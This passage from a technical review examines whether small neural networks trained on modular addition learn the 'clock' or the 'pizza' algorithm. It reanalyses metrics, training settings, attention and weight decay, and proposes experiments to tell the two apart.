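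Real neurons do have added constants, but these do not help in the simplest case. Suppose that the neurons of one frequency have evenly spread phases and that each receives r cos θ + h, where r is proportional to the distance factor and h is the constant. Extending the integral that Yip and colleagues used for angle doubling gives the strength of the doubled-angle signal:

(2/3) · r · (1 − h²/r²)^(3/2) if r is larger than |h|, and 0 otherwise

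A positive or negative constant weakens the signal, most of all for distant pairs. Zhong and colleagues list the weights of 44 neurons that serve one circle in a summing network, and the constants are all positive.

Neurons with different constants and opposing output weights could flatten the response, because a wide enough ReLU layer can approximate any continuous function of the disc's two coordinates. But the function would have to be very steep near the center. For p = 59, on a disc of radius 1, the clock's cosine changes at a rate of up to 75 per unit of distance at the innermost points, compared with at most 2 anywhere for the pizza's logit. Weight decay discourages the large weights needed to produce such a steep function.

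Small departures from the ideal disc are an easier way to reduce the dependence on distance. In Model B, two principal components explain over 99 percent of the variance in one frequency's pre-activations, which leaves up to 1 percent for other waves. A calculation that is in neither paper shows how much these waves could reduce the dependence if their phases lined up with the output weights. The last column gives the correct logit for the most distant pairs as a share of that for identical inputs, on one circle with p = 59.

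| Pre-activations | Factor on the logits | Most distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal disc | \|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)\| | 3% |
| Disc plus 1% of variance in waves at frequency 2k | \|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)\| − 0.24 cos(w_k(a − b)) | 34% |
| Disc plus 1% of variance in a wave in a + b | \|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)\| + 0.17 | 17% |

The remainder has such a large effect because ReLU weakens it less than the main wave. The main wave reaches the doubled angle only through the absolute-value part of ReLU and loses much of its strength there. The small waves already have the full angle, so they pass through the linear part. A figure of 99 percent therefore establishes the shape of the first layer but gives little information about how strongly the logits depend on distance.

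Using several circles also makes the correct logits depend less on the distance between the inputs. If one circle follows the pizza formula, the standard deviation of its correct logits is 48 percent of their mean. With three equally strong and unrelated circles, this falls to about 28 percent. If p is prime and a network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies equally, the distance factors add up to the same total for every pair of different inputs. The network's correct logits would then not depend on distance, except when a = b, even if every circle were a pizza.

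Averaging over circles cannot explain Model B, though. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, the accuracy still did not vary with a − b. Keeping one circle also removes any partner circle with twice the frequency from the embedding, which rules out the main source of the 2k waves. The remaining explanations are an unusual arrangement of the added constants, or attention that multiplies the inputs' waves.

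In these transformers, a skip connection also carries the attention output around the ReLU layer to the output weights, so the pre-activations do not show everything that reaches the logits. If attention produced waves in a + b, they could reach the logits this way even if they did not affect the neurons.

Researchers could settle this point with the released weights. For each circle of Model B, they could fit the logits with A(a − b) · cos(w_k(a + b − c)), letting the strength A vary with the distance a − b. The strength for the most distant pairs, divided by the strength for identical inputs, would be about 0.03 for a pizza and 1 for a clock. They could then reduce the first-layer pre-activations to the two coordinates of the disc and repeat the fit. If the ratio fell sharply, the small remainder discarded in this step would be the cause of Model B's clock-like logits. Otherwise, the cause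 would be the ReLU layer's constants or the path around that layer.

### The metrics, measured again

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested the two metrics that Zhong and colleagues had designed to distinguish the algorithms. They computed gradient symmetricity over all 59³ = 205,379 triples (misprinted in the paper as 205,370) instead of a sample of 100.

They summarized each network by the average and standard deviation of each metric, then compared architectures by the maximum mean discrepancy:

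| Architectures | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform and learned attention | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Summing and uniform attention | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Summing and learned attention | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Learned attention and concatenating | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Uniform attention and concatenating | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Summing and concatenating | 1.347 | 1.249 |

Transformers with uniform attention and those with learned attention overlap heavily on distance irrelevance, which Zhong and colleagues consider the decisive test for the pizza algorithm. Gradient symmetricity separates them much better. Comparing only the averages gives nearly the same values, 0.773 and 0.211. No threshold on either metric separates the two kinds completely.

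Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two transformers are very close under all metrics. That is a fair summary for distance irrelevance, but not for gradient symmetricity. The gap in gradient symmetricity is the smallest in its column but still large, and they label it a "very strong difference" in their own table.

They also conclude that both transformers are far from vector addition, because both differ so much from the summing network. This fits poorly with their main argument that the first layers of all three architectures perform vector addition. The two findings are compatible if the first layer does not determine the logits. The first layers of all three architectures mostly form discs, yet the summing network differs from both transformers in how much its correct logits depend on distance. The shape of the first layer therefore does not reliably indicate this dependence,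 which is the property that defines the pizza algorithm.

The overlap in distance irrelevance is better evidence that architecture is an unreliable predictor of the algorithm than that all the networks run one algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label networks by architecture, calling every learned-attention transformer a clock and every uniform-attention transformer a pizza. Zhong and colleagues use the metrics to label each network, and they found a pizza among wide transformers with learned attention. If learned attention sometimes produces pizzas and sometimes clocks, the two architectures will overlap in distance irrelevance even if the algorithms differ.

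In the new measurements, the learned-attention networks covered a wide range between the summing and concatenating networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute a network's place in this range to how well its frequencies complement each other and how far its neurons' activity shifts away from pairs with a = b. They argue that the metrics detect only whether the neurons' two phases differ.

The first factor complicates that reading because distance irrelevance rises when circles with well-chosen frequencies even out each other's weak pairs. Two networks can therefore have neurons with equal phases and still get different scores. The second factor fits that reading better, but gradient symmetricity would also fall if attention multiplied the inputs' waves, so a low score is not enough to identify the cause.

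Plotting the ratio between distant and identical pairs for each circle would be more informative than either whole-network score. If the ratios clustered near 0.03 and near 1 across many learned-attention networks, there would be two algorithms, whatever the first layers looked like. A continuous spread would favor the view that clock and pizza are the ends of one range.

### Different training settings

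The transformers in the later comparison are not replications of those in the main experiments of Zhong and colleagues. The table shows the settings for both.

| Setting | Zhong and colleagues | Later study, learned attention | Later study, uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00075 | 0.00025 |
| Weight decay | 2 | 0.000025 | 0.000001 |
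| ReLU neurons | 512 by default | 1,024 (512 in one appendix) | 1,024 (512 in one appendix) |
| Pairs per update | All training pairs | 59 | 59 |
| Share of pairs used for training | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The summing and concatenating networks in the later study had a weight decay of 0.0001, the highest value it used.

The weight decay values of 2 and 0.000025 can't be compared directly, because the two studies apply decay differently. Zhong and colleagues use AdamW, which shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion, here 0.2 percent per update. The later study adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, and Adam then divides each weight's combined gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so the penalty's effect depends on how large those gradients are. It would match the 0.2 percent for a weight whose typical gradient is about 0.00001 with the learned-attention settings,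 or about 0.0000001 with the uniform-attention settings. For weights with larger gradients, the later study's decay is weaker.

Weaker weight decay could explain some of the overlap in distance irrelevance. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that weight decay reduces the role of partner circles. If so, the new uniform-attention networks may have kept more of the correction these circles provide, which would make their logits depend less on distance, more like those of networks with learned attention.

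The number of neurons could have the opposite effect on learned-attention networks. The later study kept the embedding width at 128 but, according to its list of settings, used twice as many neurons. On Zhong and colleagues' account, more learned-attention networks should learn the pizza algorithm at that size. But Zhong and colleagues always varied the number of neurons together with the embedding width, so they did not test the effect of the neurons alone.

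Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues can reply that the first-layer result does not depend on fine details of training. McCracken and colleagues found close fits over much of a grid with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0025 and weight decays of up to 0.001. But McCracken and colleagues also used Adam with a penalty in the loss, so the grid does not include Zhong and colleagues' form of weight decay. For networks trained with the original settings, the evidence for the disc comes from the two released models, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plot only one frequency from each.

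A direct test would be to train both kinds of transformer under both sets of settings, then change the optimizer, weight decay, batch size and number of neurons one at a time. If the overlap between the architectures shrank as weight decay rose, the two research groups would mostly be describing different networks. Zhong and colleagues used 226 GPU-days for their whole project and expected a replication to need far less.

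### Whether attention multiplies

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say in their main text that the clock does not occur naturally, but an appendix describes some multiplication by attention. In transformers with learned attention, some first-layer neurons receive two waves of the same frequency. One is the usual wave in a plus a wave in b, and the other is a second-order term, a wave in a + b. (The printed formula for the second-order term also contains the candidate answer c, which a pre-activation cannot depend on, so c presumably stands for a fixed phase.)

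When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues summed the activity of all neurons of one frequency, faint patches appeared away from the line a = b, but only in the model with learned attention. They attribute the patches to a few neurons with a second-order term and conclude that attention acts as a nonlinear layer too weak to give every neuron such a term.

A short calculation shows where the term comes from and why it tends to be small. If a head gives the share s to a and 1 − s to b, its output is:

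½(v_a + v_b) + (s − ½)(v_a − v_b)

Here v_a and v_b are the head's transformed copies of the inputs. The first part is the pizza's average. The second part multiplies if s varies with the inputs. Write x for w_k a and y for w_k b, and suppose that s − ½ equals β(cos x − cos y) and that v_a and v_b contain cos x and cos y. The second part is then:

β(cos x − cos y)² = β(cos² x + cos² y) − β cos(x + y) − β cos(x − y)

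The term in cos(x + y) is a coordinate of the clock's point. Because s must stay between 0 and 1, β can be at most ¼. At that limit, the wave in a + b has one eighth of the variance of the averaged waves, so a single head of this kind multiplies only weakly.

The limit does not apply to several heads together. If a second head reverses both the sign of the transformed copies and the change in the shares, the averaged parts of the two heads cancel and the multiplying parts add up. The transformers in both studies have four heads, so attention could in principle supply mostly products. Only experiments can show whether training produces such an arrangement.

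Model B's low gradient symmetricity suggests that its attention does more than average the two embeddings. Zhong and colleagues still found the asymmetry when they looked only at the first six principal components, which contain the main circles. But a gradient also measures how the output changes when a number moves off its circle, towards or away from the center, which never happens in the data. A network could therefore produce a disc for all 3,481 pairs and still have unequal gradients.

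Even a small second-order term could matter for the logits, as the calculation for the disc showed. Attention could therefore be only weakly nonlinear and still change the output pattern, as Zhong and colleagues claim. Weak nonlinearity fits less well with their claim that the network adds angles before the ReLU layer, because most of what the neurons receive is still a sum of separate waves.

### A diffusion model and a transformer with variables

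Two studies from 2026 looked at how attention and the following layer divide the work in other systems, and they found opposite arrangements.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, to add modulo p = 23. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received images of two letters and a field of noise, and had to turn the noise into the letter for their sum. It had a single transformer layer and was trained on 90 percent of the pairs. Kim and colleagues always held out (a, b) and (b, a) together so that the model could not answer a test pair by swapping the numbers in a training pair.

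In the version with one fixed image per letter, the attention shares and the transformed copies of the inputs both contained waves, mainly at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. In the pre-activations of the feed-forward layer, which uses GeLU where the other transformers use ReLU, products such as cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b) dominated, and waves that depend on only one of the two numbers had largely disappeared.

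Products alone do not show that the model computes a sum, because cos x cos y contains both cos(x − y) and cos(x + y). Kim and colleagues therefore estimated which directions in the pre-activations corresponded to the image of the correct answer. Along these directions, the products had the signs and pairings that the angle-addition identities require. This result is close to the original description of the clock and shows that attention can do most of the multiplication before the first nonlinear neurons.

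Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found a different arrangement in a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. The model had to do addition modulo 59 with variables. For example, after reading c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, it had to compute b + 19. The attention layers located the two numbers, and the feed-forward layer after the second attention layer added them.

To test this, Exoo and colleagues removed the part of attention that computes how much weight each position gets. They passed each number through the second head's output-value matrix, which determines what information attention copies, then added the two results and fed the sum to the feed-forward layer and the output weights. This reduced network was right on all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94 percent). The pre-activations closely matched a wave in a plus a wave in b.

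Exoo and colleagues write that formula with separate phases for the two numbers and do not ask whether the network is a clock or a pizza. But the reduced network passes both numbers through the same matrix before adding them, so a single-frequency neuron must have φ_L = φ_R, and its first-layer shape is a disc even though the attention is learned. The reduced network also has no added constants, so by the earlier argument, if each neuron has only one frequency, every circle's contribution to the logits must contain the distance factor. Exoo and colleagues did not measure this, but it would be easy to check.

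The two systems use attention for different purposes. In the diffusion model, attention only has to combine two numbers in fixed positions, so the attention weights can vary with the numbers' values. In *Assign and Add*, the single head in the second layer has to find the right numbers wherever they appear in the sequence, and attention weights that also varied with the numbers' values would interfere with finding them. This may be why one system multiplies in attention and the other does not, although the systems also differ in their outputs, training and activation functions. Together, they are evidence against any general rule that learned attention always or never produces a clock.

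Two tests would show how much Model B's attention multiplies. Any pre-activation table is the sum of a function of a, a function of b, and a remainder, and row and column averages recover the two functions. The remainder is zero for a single-frequency neuron and the whole table for a neuron that receives only the clock's wave in a + b. Researchers could measure the remainder for every neuron and for the attention output itself, which would include the path around the ReLU layer. They could also fix each head's attention shares at their averages over all pairs. If Model B's logits then began to depend on a − b as Model A's do, its varying attention would explain the difference between the two networks.

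## What sets the phases and the dependence on distance

If the unifying accounts are right, a theory has to predict two measurable quantities rather than "clock" or "pizza". The first is how the phase differences φ_L − φ_R vary among the neurons of one frequency. The distance r used in the margin calculation summarizes this variation, from 0 for a balanced torus to 1 for a disc. The second is how strongly a circle's correct logit depends on a − b. This is measured by a strength ratio, the correct logit at the worst value of a − b divided by the correct logit at the best, which ranges from about 0.03 for a pizza to 1 for a clock.

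If a network only adds waves before the ReLU layer, the phase differences largely determine the strength ratio. Averaging the distance factor over the neurons gives, apart from smaller terms:

(2/π) · (1 + ⅔ · r · cos(w_k(a − b) + θ))

Here θ is the average phase difference. At r = 0.24, for example, the strength at the worst distance is about 73 percent of the strength at the best. But r alone does not determine how much the logits depend on distance. Model B's first layer is a disc, so its r is close to 1, yet its logits depend little on distance.

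### Adding, concatenating and separate embeddings

Zhong and colleagues also trained five kinds of network without attention, called Models α, β, γ, δ and α′. These labels are unrelated to the attention rate α. In the formulas, x₁ and x₂ are the embeddings of a and b, [x₁; x₂] is their concatenation, and each L is a trainable linear layer.

| Model | Logits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| α | L₂(ReLU(L₁(x₁ + x₂))) | Less pizza-like than β and γ |
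| β | L₃(ReLU(L₂(ReLU(L₁(x₁ + x₂))))) | Lower distance irrelevance and higher circularity than α |
| γ | L₃(ReLU(L₂(ReLU(L₁(x₁) + L₁(x₂))))) | Very similar to β |
| δ | L₂(ReLU(L₁([x₁; x₂]))) | Very high distance irrelevance, more often non-circular |
| α′ | As α, but a and b have separate embedding tables | Roughly the same as α |

The embeddings and hidden layers all have 256 values, and the data and training match those of the transformers.

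Models β and γ differ only in how many times L₁'s bias is added, so they can compute the same functions, and it is unsurprising that they agree. The second ReLU in Model β also seems to matter little. In the network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, removing it left accuracy at 100 percent and slightly lowered the loss. Without that ReLU, the network is in effect a Model α with two consecutive linear layers before the logits.

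Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra linear layer makes β and γ more pizza-like, but don't explain how. One conjecture is that weight decay on two consecutive linear layers reduces the number of circles, as it may do in networks with a learned embedding. With fewer circles, there would be less averaging over distances, so the total logits would depend more on a − b.

### Why Model α′ matters

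The contrast between α and δ has an easy explanation, since only δ lets a neuron's two phases differ.

Model α′ shows that this explanation is incomplete. Its two tables can place the circles for a and b in different planes of the 256-dimensional space. The sum then still contains all four coordinates of the torus, and each neuron's two phases can vary independently. In fact, α′ and δ can compute the same functions. Model α′ can copy any Model δ if L₁ passes its input on unchanged, one table stores each neuron's response to a, and the other stores its response to b. This works because the embedding has as many values as there are neurons. Yet α′ behaves like α, so the difference between α′ and δ must come from training.

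Sharing weights does not by itself explain the result either. Model α′ has separate embeddings and a shared first layer, and Model δ has a shared embedding and separate first-layer weights, but only δ has very high distance irrelevance.

The circles also tended to align in Zhong and colleagues' transformers with separate embedding tables. In the shifted pizza, the correct logits on one circle peak near 6 and 3. Neighboring numbers on that circle differ by 18, so ten steps add up to 180, which is 3 modulo 59. One circle is therefore rotated by ten positions, or about 61 degrees, relative to the other. Both circles lie in the same plane, so all the neurons of that frequency have the same phase difference. The first layer is still a disc, and the distance factor still exists but peaks at a different distance.

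### Does weight decay favor the disc?

One possible cause is that weight decay on stacked linear layers favors low rank, and therefore favors the rank-2 disc over the rank-4 torus. The following calculation, which is not in any of the papers, shows why this preference could affect α′ and δ differently.

In both models, the neurons' responses to the inputs are the product of an embedding and a first layer. By a standard result, the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a given product is twice the sum of the product's singular values, which measure its strength along each independent direction. The table gives that sum for one frequency with N equally strong neurons, in units of √(pN).

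| Model | Equal phases | Independent phases |
|---|---|---|
| α′ | 1.41 | 2 |
| δ | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In Model α′, equal phases let both inputs use the same two directions of the embedding space, which lowers the weight decay penalty by 29 percent. Weight decay therefore favors learning a disc in α′. It has no such effect in Model δ, because the two inputs share an embedding table and so use the same two directions whatever the phases are.

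For intermediate cases in α′, the sum is √(1 + r) + √(1 − r). It barely changes near r = 0 but rises steeply as r falls below 1. At r = 0.98, where the two extra directions hold only 1 percent of the variance, the sum is already 9 percent higher than for a perfect disc. So once the phase differences are nearly equal, weight decay pushes strongly to make them exactly equal. It does not penalize an offset shared by all the phase differences, which fits the shifted pizza.

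The transformers resemble α′ more than δ, because both numbers reach the neurons through the same input weights. If A is the combined effect of the attention heads' weights under uniform attention, a reaches the neurons as A·E_a and b as E_b + A·E_b, since the skip connection adds E_b. The circles for a and b could lie in different planes, but weight decay would favor putting them in the same plane. This effect could also explain why neurons in transformers with learned attention have nearly equal phases even though the architecture does not require it.

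The calculation shows only that low rank allows smaller weights in these two layers. The smallest lead is larger with independent phases, so a disc may need larger weights elsewhere to reach the same loss. The calculation also does not show that training finds the low-rank solution. Mehendale and Chopra's experiment is a reason for caution, because writing the first layer of their network as a product of two tables reduced its effective rank only slightly.

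In a later comparison of four architectures, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used stronger weight decay for learned attention than for uniform attention, yet the phases varied more under learned attention. Weight decay alone would produce the opposite, but the learning rate and the attention itself also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. They suggest instead that unequal phases are harder to learn with uniform attention.

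### Width and initialization

Wider networks have more room for the torus, which needs four embedding dimensions per circle instead of two. A torus with seven circles would need 28 dimensions, which is nearly all of the 32 in the narrowest transformers of Zhong and colleagues' sweep but only a small part of the 512 in the widest. Narrow networks learned pizzas less often than wide ones in that sweep. They would have learned them more often if lack of room produced pizzas, so lack of room cannot explain the effect of width.

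The number of neurons also affects r. If N neurons have random phase differences, r is typically about 0.89/√N by chance. For a group of 14 neurons, like one that McCracken and colleagues show, this gives 0.24, the value used in the example above. A network with few neurons per frequency can therefore depend on distance even if nothing in its training favors equal phases. Whether width also changes how training arranges the phases is an open question. McCracken and colleagues experimented with wider networks, but they tested how well single waves fit the neurons, not how the phase differences were distributed.

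The theory of He and colleagues proves that initialization affects the choice of frequency. It cannot show whether initialization also affects the phase difference, because summing the inputs in its setup fixes that difference at zero.

Random initialization does not explain why α′ and δ turn out differently. Two random planes in a 256-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the phases start out nearly independent in both. Training must then bring the two circles in α′ together. Weight decay could do this, but so could the gradients. Both tables learn through the same first layer, so a direction that this layer amplifies grows faster in both tables. Alignment could then occur without weight decay, although this too is a conjecture.

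The symmetry argument for independent phases also fails for α′. It relies on rotating each neuron's phases separately, but in α′ rotating one table changes the phases of all the neurons together. This symmetry makes every offset between the two circles equally likely, but it does not make phase differences vary within a network.

### Changing attention and length before training

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested two changes to one-layer transformers, made before training them on addition modulo 113. Each setting used 30 percent of the pairs for training and ten random seeds. One change fixed the attention shares at one third each for a, b and the equals sign. The other rescaled the vector at each stage to length 1 and bounded the logits, so that the network could store information only in the vector's direction.

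Both changes removed the long delay before generalization. With learned attention and a learning rate of 0.0001, transformers with LayerNorm, a standard and less strict form of rescaling, needed 54,160 passes on average, while the length-1 networks needed about 2,400. With uniform attention, all ten LayerNorm networks reached perfect test accuracy, and their training and test accuracy rose together. The uniform-attention runs also used a different optimizer setting, so attention may not account for the whole improvement.

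Yildirim hypothesizes that letting vector length vary allows the pizza algorithm, while fixing it favors the clock. The experiments do not test this, because they measured how quickly the networks generalized and how well waves in a + b described them, and both algorithms produce such waves. Yildirim also describes the pizza algorithm as fragmented and reliant on memorization, which is doubtful because Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks answer unseen pairs correctly. Uniform attention, the setting most closely associated with pizzas, was one of the two changes that removed the delay before generalization.

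Rescaling can also make a pizza look more like a clock. Suppose a network averages its inputs on three equally strong circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and the inputs differ by 26. Without rescaling, the correct logit is 30 percent of its value for identical inputs. If the network rescales the combined vector to length 1, the figure rises to 82 percent, though the circle with frequency 17 remains weak compared with the other two. Rescaling could therefore raise distance irrelevance without changing how the network combines its inputs. The effect would be smaller in a real network, because the vector also contains parts unrelated to the circles.

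Yildirim also trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task in which the order of the inputs matters. LayerNorm networks with uniform attention still reached a peak test accuracy of about 99 percent, so they could tell the first input from the second. This suggests that uniform attention does not enforce symmetry between the inputs in that architecture, although the paper describes it as doing so. If networks of this kind have equal phases on addition, training probably made them equal.

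Weight decay has a different effect in the length-1 networks. With uniform attention, all ten networks reached perfect accuracy without weight decay, but only six did with it. If a network immediately rescales every embedding, shrinking the embedding table doesn't change the output. Weight decay then can't penalize particular solutions through the size of the table, though it does make each update larger relative to the weights. The low-rank calculation assumes no such rescaling. This assumption holds for Zhong and colleagues' transformers, but a prediction for them might not carry over to networks with LayerNorm.

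### Features that change while the loss is flat

Zhong and colleagues saw pizza-like patterns fade as a transformer with ordinary attention trained, so the stage of training matters too. The training loss is a poor indicator of that stage. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 ReLU networks with p = 31, 512 neurons and separate weights for the two inputs. Before starting these runs, they chose an interval between updates 4,500 and 12,000. In that interval, every network answered all the training pairs correctly and its loss varied by less than 8 percent, but accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to between 92 and 98 percent.

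The features also changed, with the share of the neurons' activity that depended only on a + b rising from about 0.02 to between 0.115 and 0.116. A calculation that is not in the paper gives 0.114 for ideal single-frequency ReLU neurons, so the networks seem to have ended the interval close to that form. Changing a neuron's phases only shifts its pattern over the input pairs, so the ideal value is the same for every phase difference and this measure cannot show whether a disc or a torus formed.

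These networks were trained with an unusual method in which every update has a fixed length, however small the gradient, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is almost flat. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan replaced this method with a normalized gradient in deeper networks, the loss kept falling while accuracy on unseen pairs rose. Whether the loss is flat during generalization therefore depends on the optimizer.

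They also proved that such changes can happen from specially constructed starting weights. In one theorem, the training set contains only pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, so about half of all distances never appear in training. The network goes from failing on every pair at the missing distances to answering all of them correctly, while its training loss stays within 0.0201 of log p. Training loss can therefore be a very poor guide to how a network treats distances outside the training set.

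In a one-block transformer with p = 113, the training loss rose by a median of 33 percent over ten runs while accuracy on unseen pairs improved. The transformer had a separate output multiplier that shrank during training, and the loss fell when this multiplier was held constant.

None of these experiments measured whether a network changed from one algorithm to the other, but they show that researchers cannot assume a network has settled on an algorithm once its loss levels off. Two networks with the same training loss can be at different stages, so the phase differences and strength ratios have to be tracked directly.

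### What a predictive theory would have to output

A predictive theory would take the attention rate, width and weight decay as inputs, with the other settings fixed. The fixed settings would include the modulus, optimizer, learning rate, size of the starting weights, share of pairs used for training and number of updates. The theory would also have to separate width into embedding size, number of heads and number of neurons.

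For each combination, the theory would give the probability distribution of r and of the strength ratio over many random seeds. The boundary would be the surface on which, for example, half of the circles have a strength ratio below 0.5. Since a single architecture can produce both outcomes, the theory would also have to predict how quickly the odds change on either side of the boundary. It would have to specify the surface before the test networks are trained, because a curve fitted to finished runs, like the one from Zhong and colleagues' logistic regression, only describes those runs.

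To fit known results, a theory must predict that the boundary between the clock and pizza algorithms moves to higher attention rates in wider networks, and that a transformer of width 1,024 with full attention sometimes learns the pizza algorithm. If the theory covers networks without attention, it must also explain why α′ resembles α and not δ.

Three experiments could refute the main candidates.

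Researchers could test the low-rank account by training α′ both in its usual form and with two layers merged, so that each input has one table that feeds the neurons directly. Both forms compute the same functions, but in the merged form the sum of squared weights is the same for every r, so weight decay does not directly favor a disc. The low-rank account predicts an r near 1 in the usual form and near 0 in the merged form. If r were the same in both, the account would be wrong. Researchers could also train a third version that keeps the two layers separate, without applying weight decay to them. If r stayed near 1, weight decay would not be necessary for alignment, and growth through the shared layer would become the more likely cause.

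**Choosing the starting planes.** Researchers could initialize some α′ networks with the circles for a and b in the same plane, and others with the circles in perpendicular planes, at several levels of weight decay. If the final r depended on the starting planes, no theory based only on attention rate, width and weight decay could be complete. If it didn't, that would be evidence against theories that attribute the phases to initialization.

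Researchers could pick two attention rates on opposite sides of the boundary and gradually change networks from one to the other during training, early in some runs and late in others. If training eventually settles on the solution that needs the smallest weights, every network should, after enough further training, match those that had the new rate from the start. If early growth determines the outcome, networks that switch late should keep the strength ratios typical of their old rate. Training would have to continue well past the point where the loss levels off, because a network that still resembles its old type at that point may only be changing slowly.
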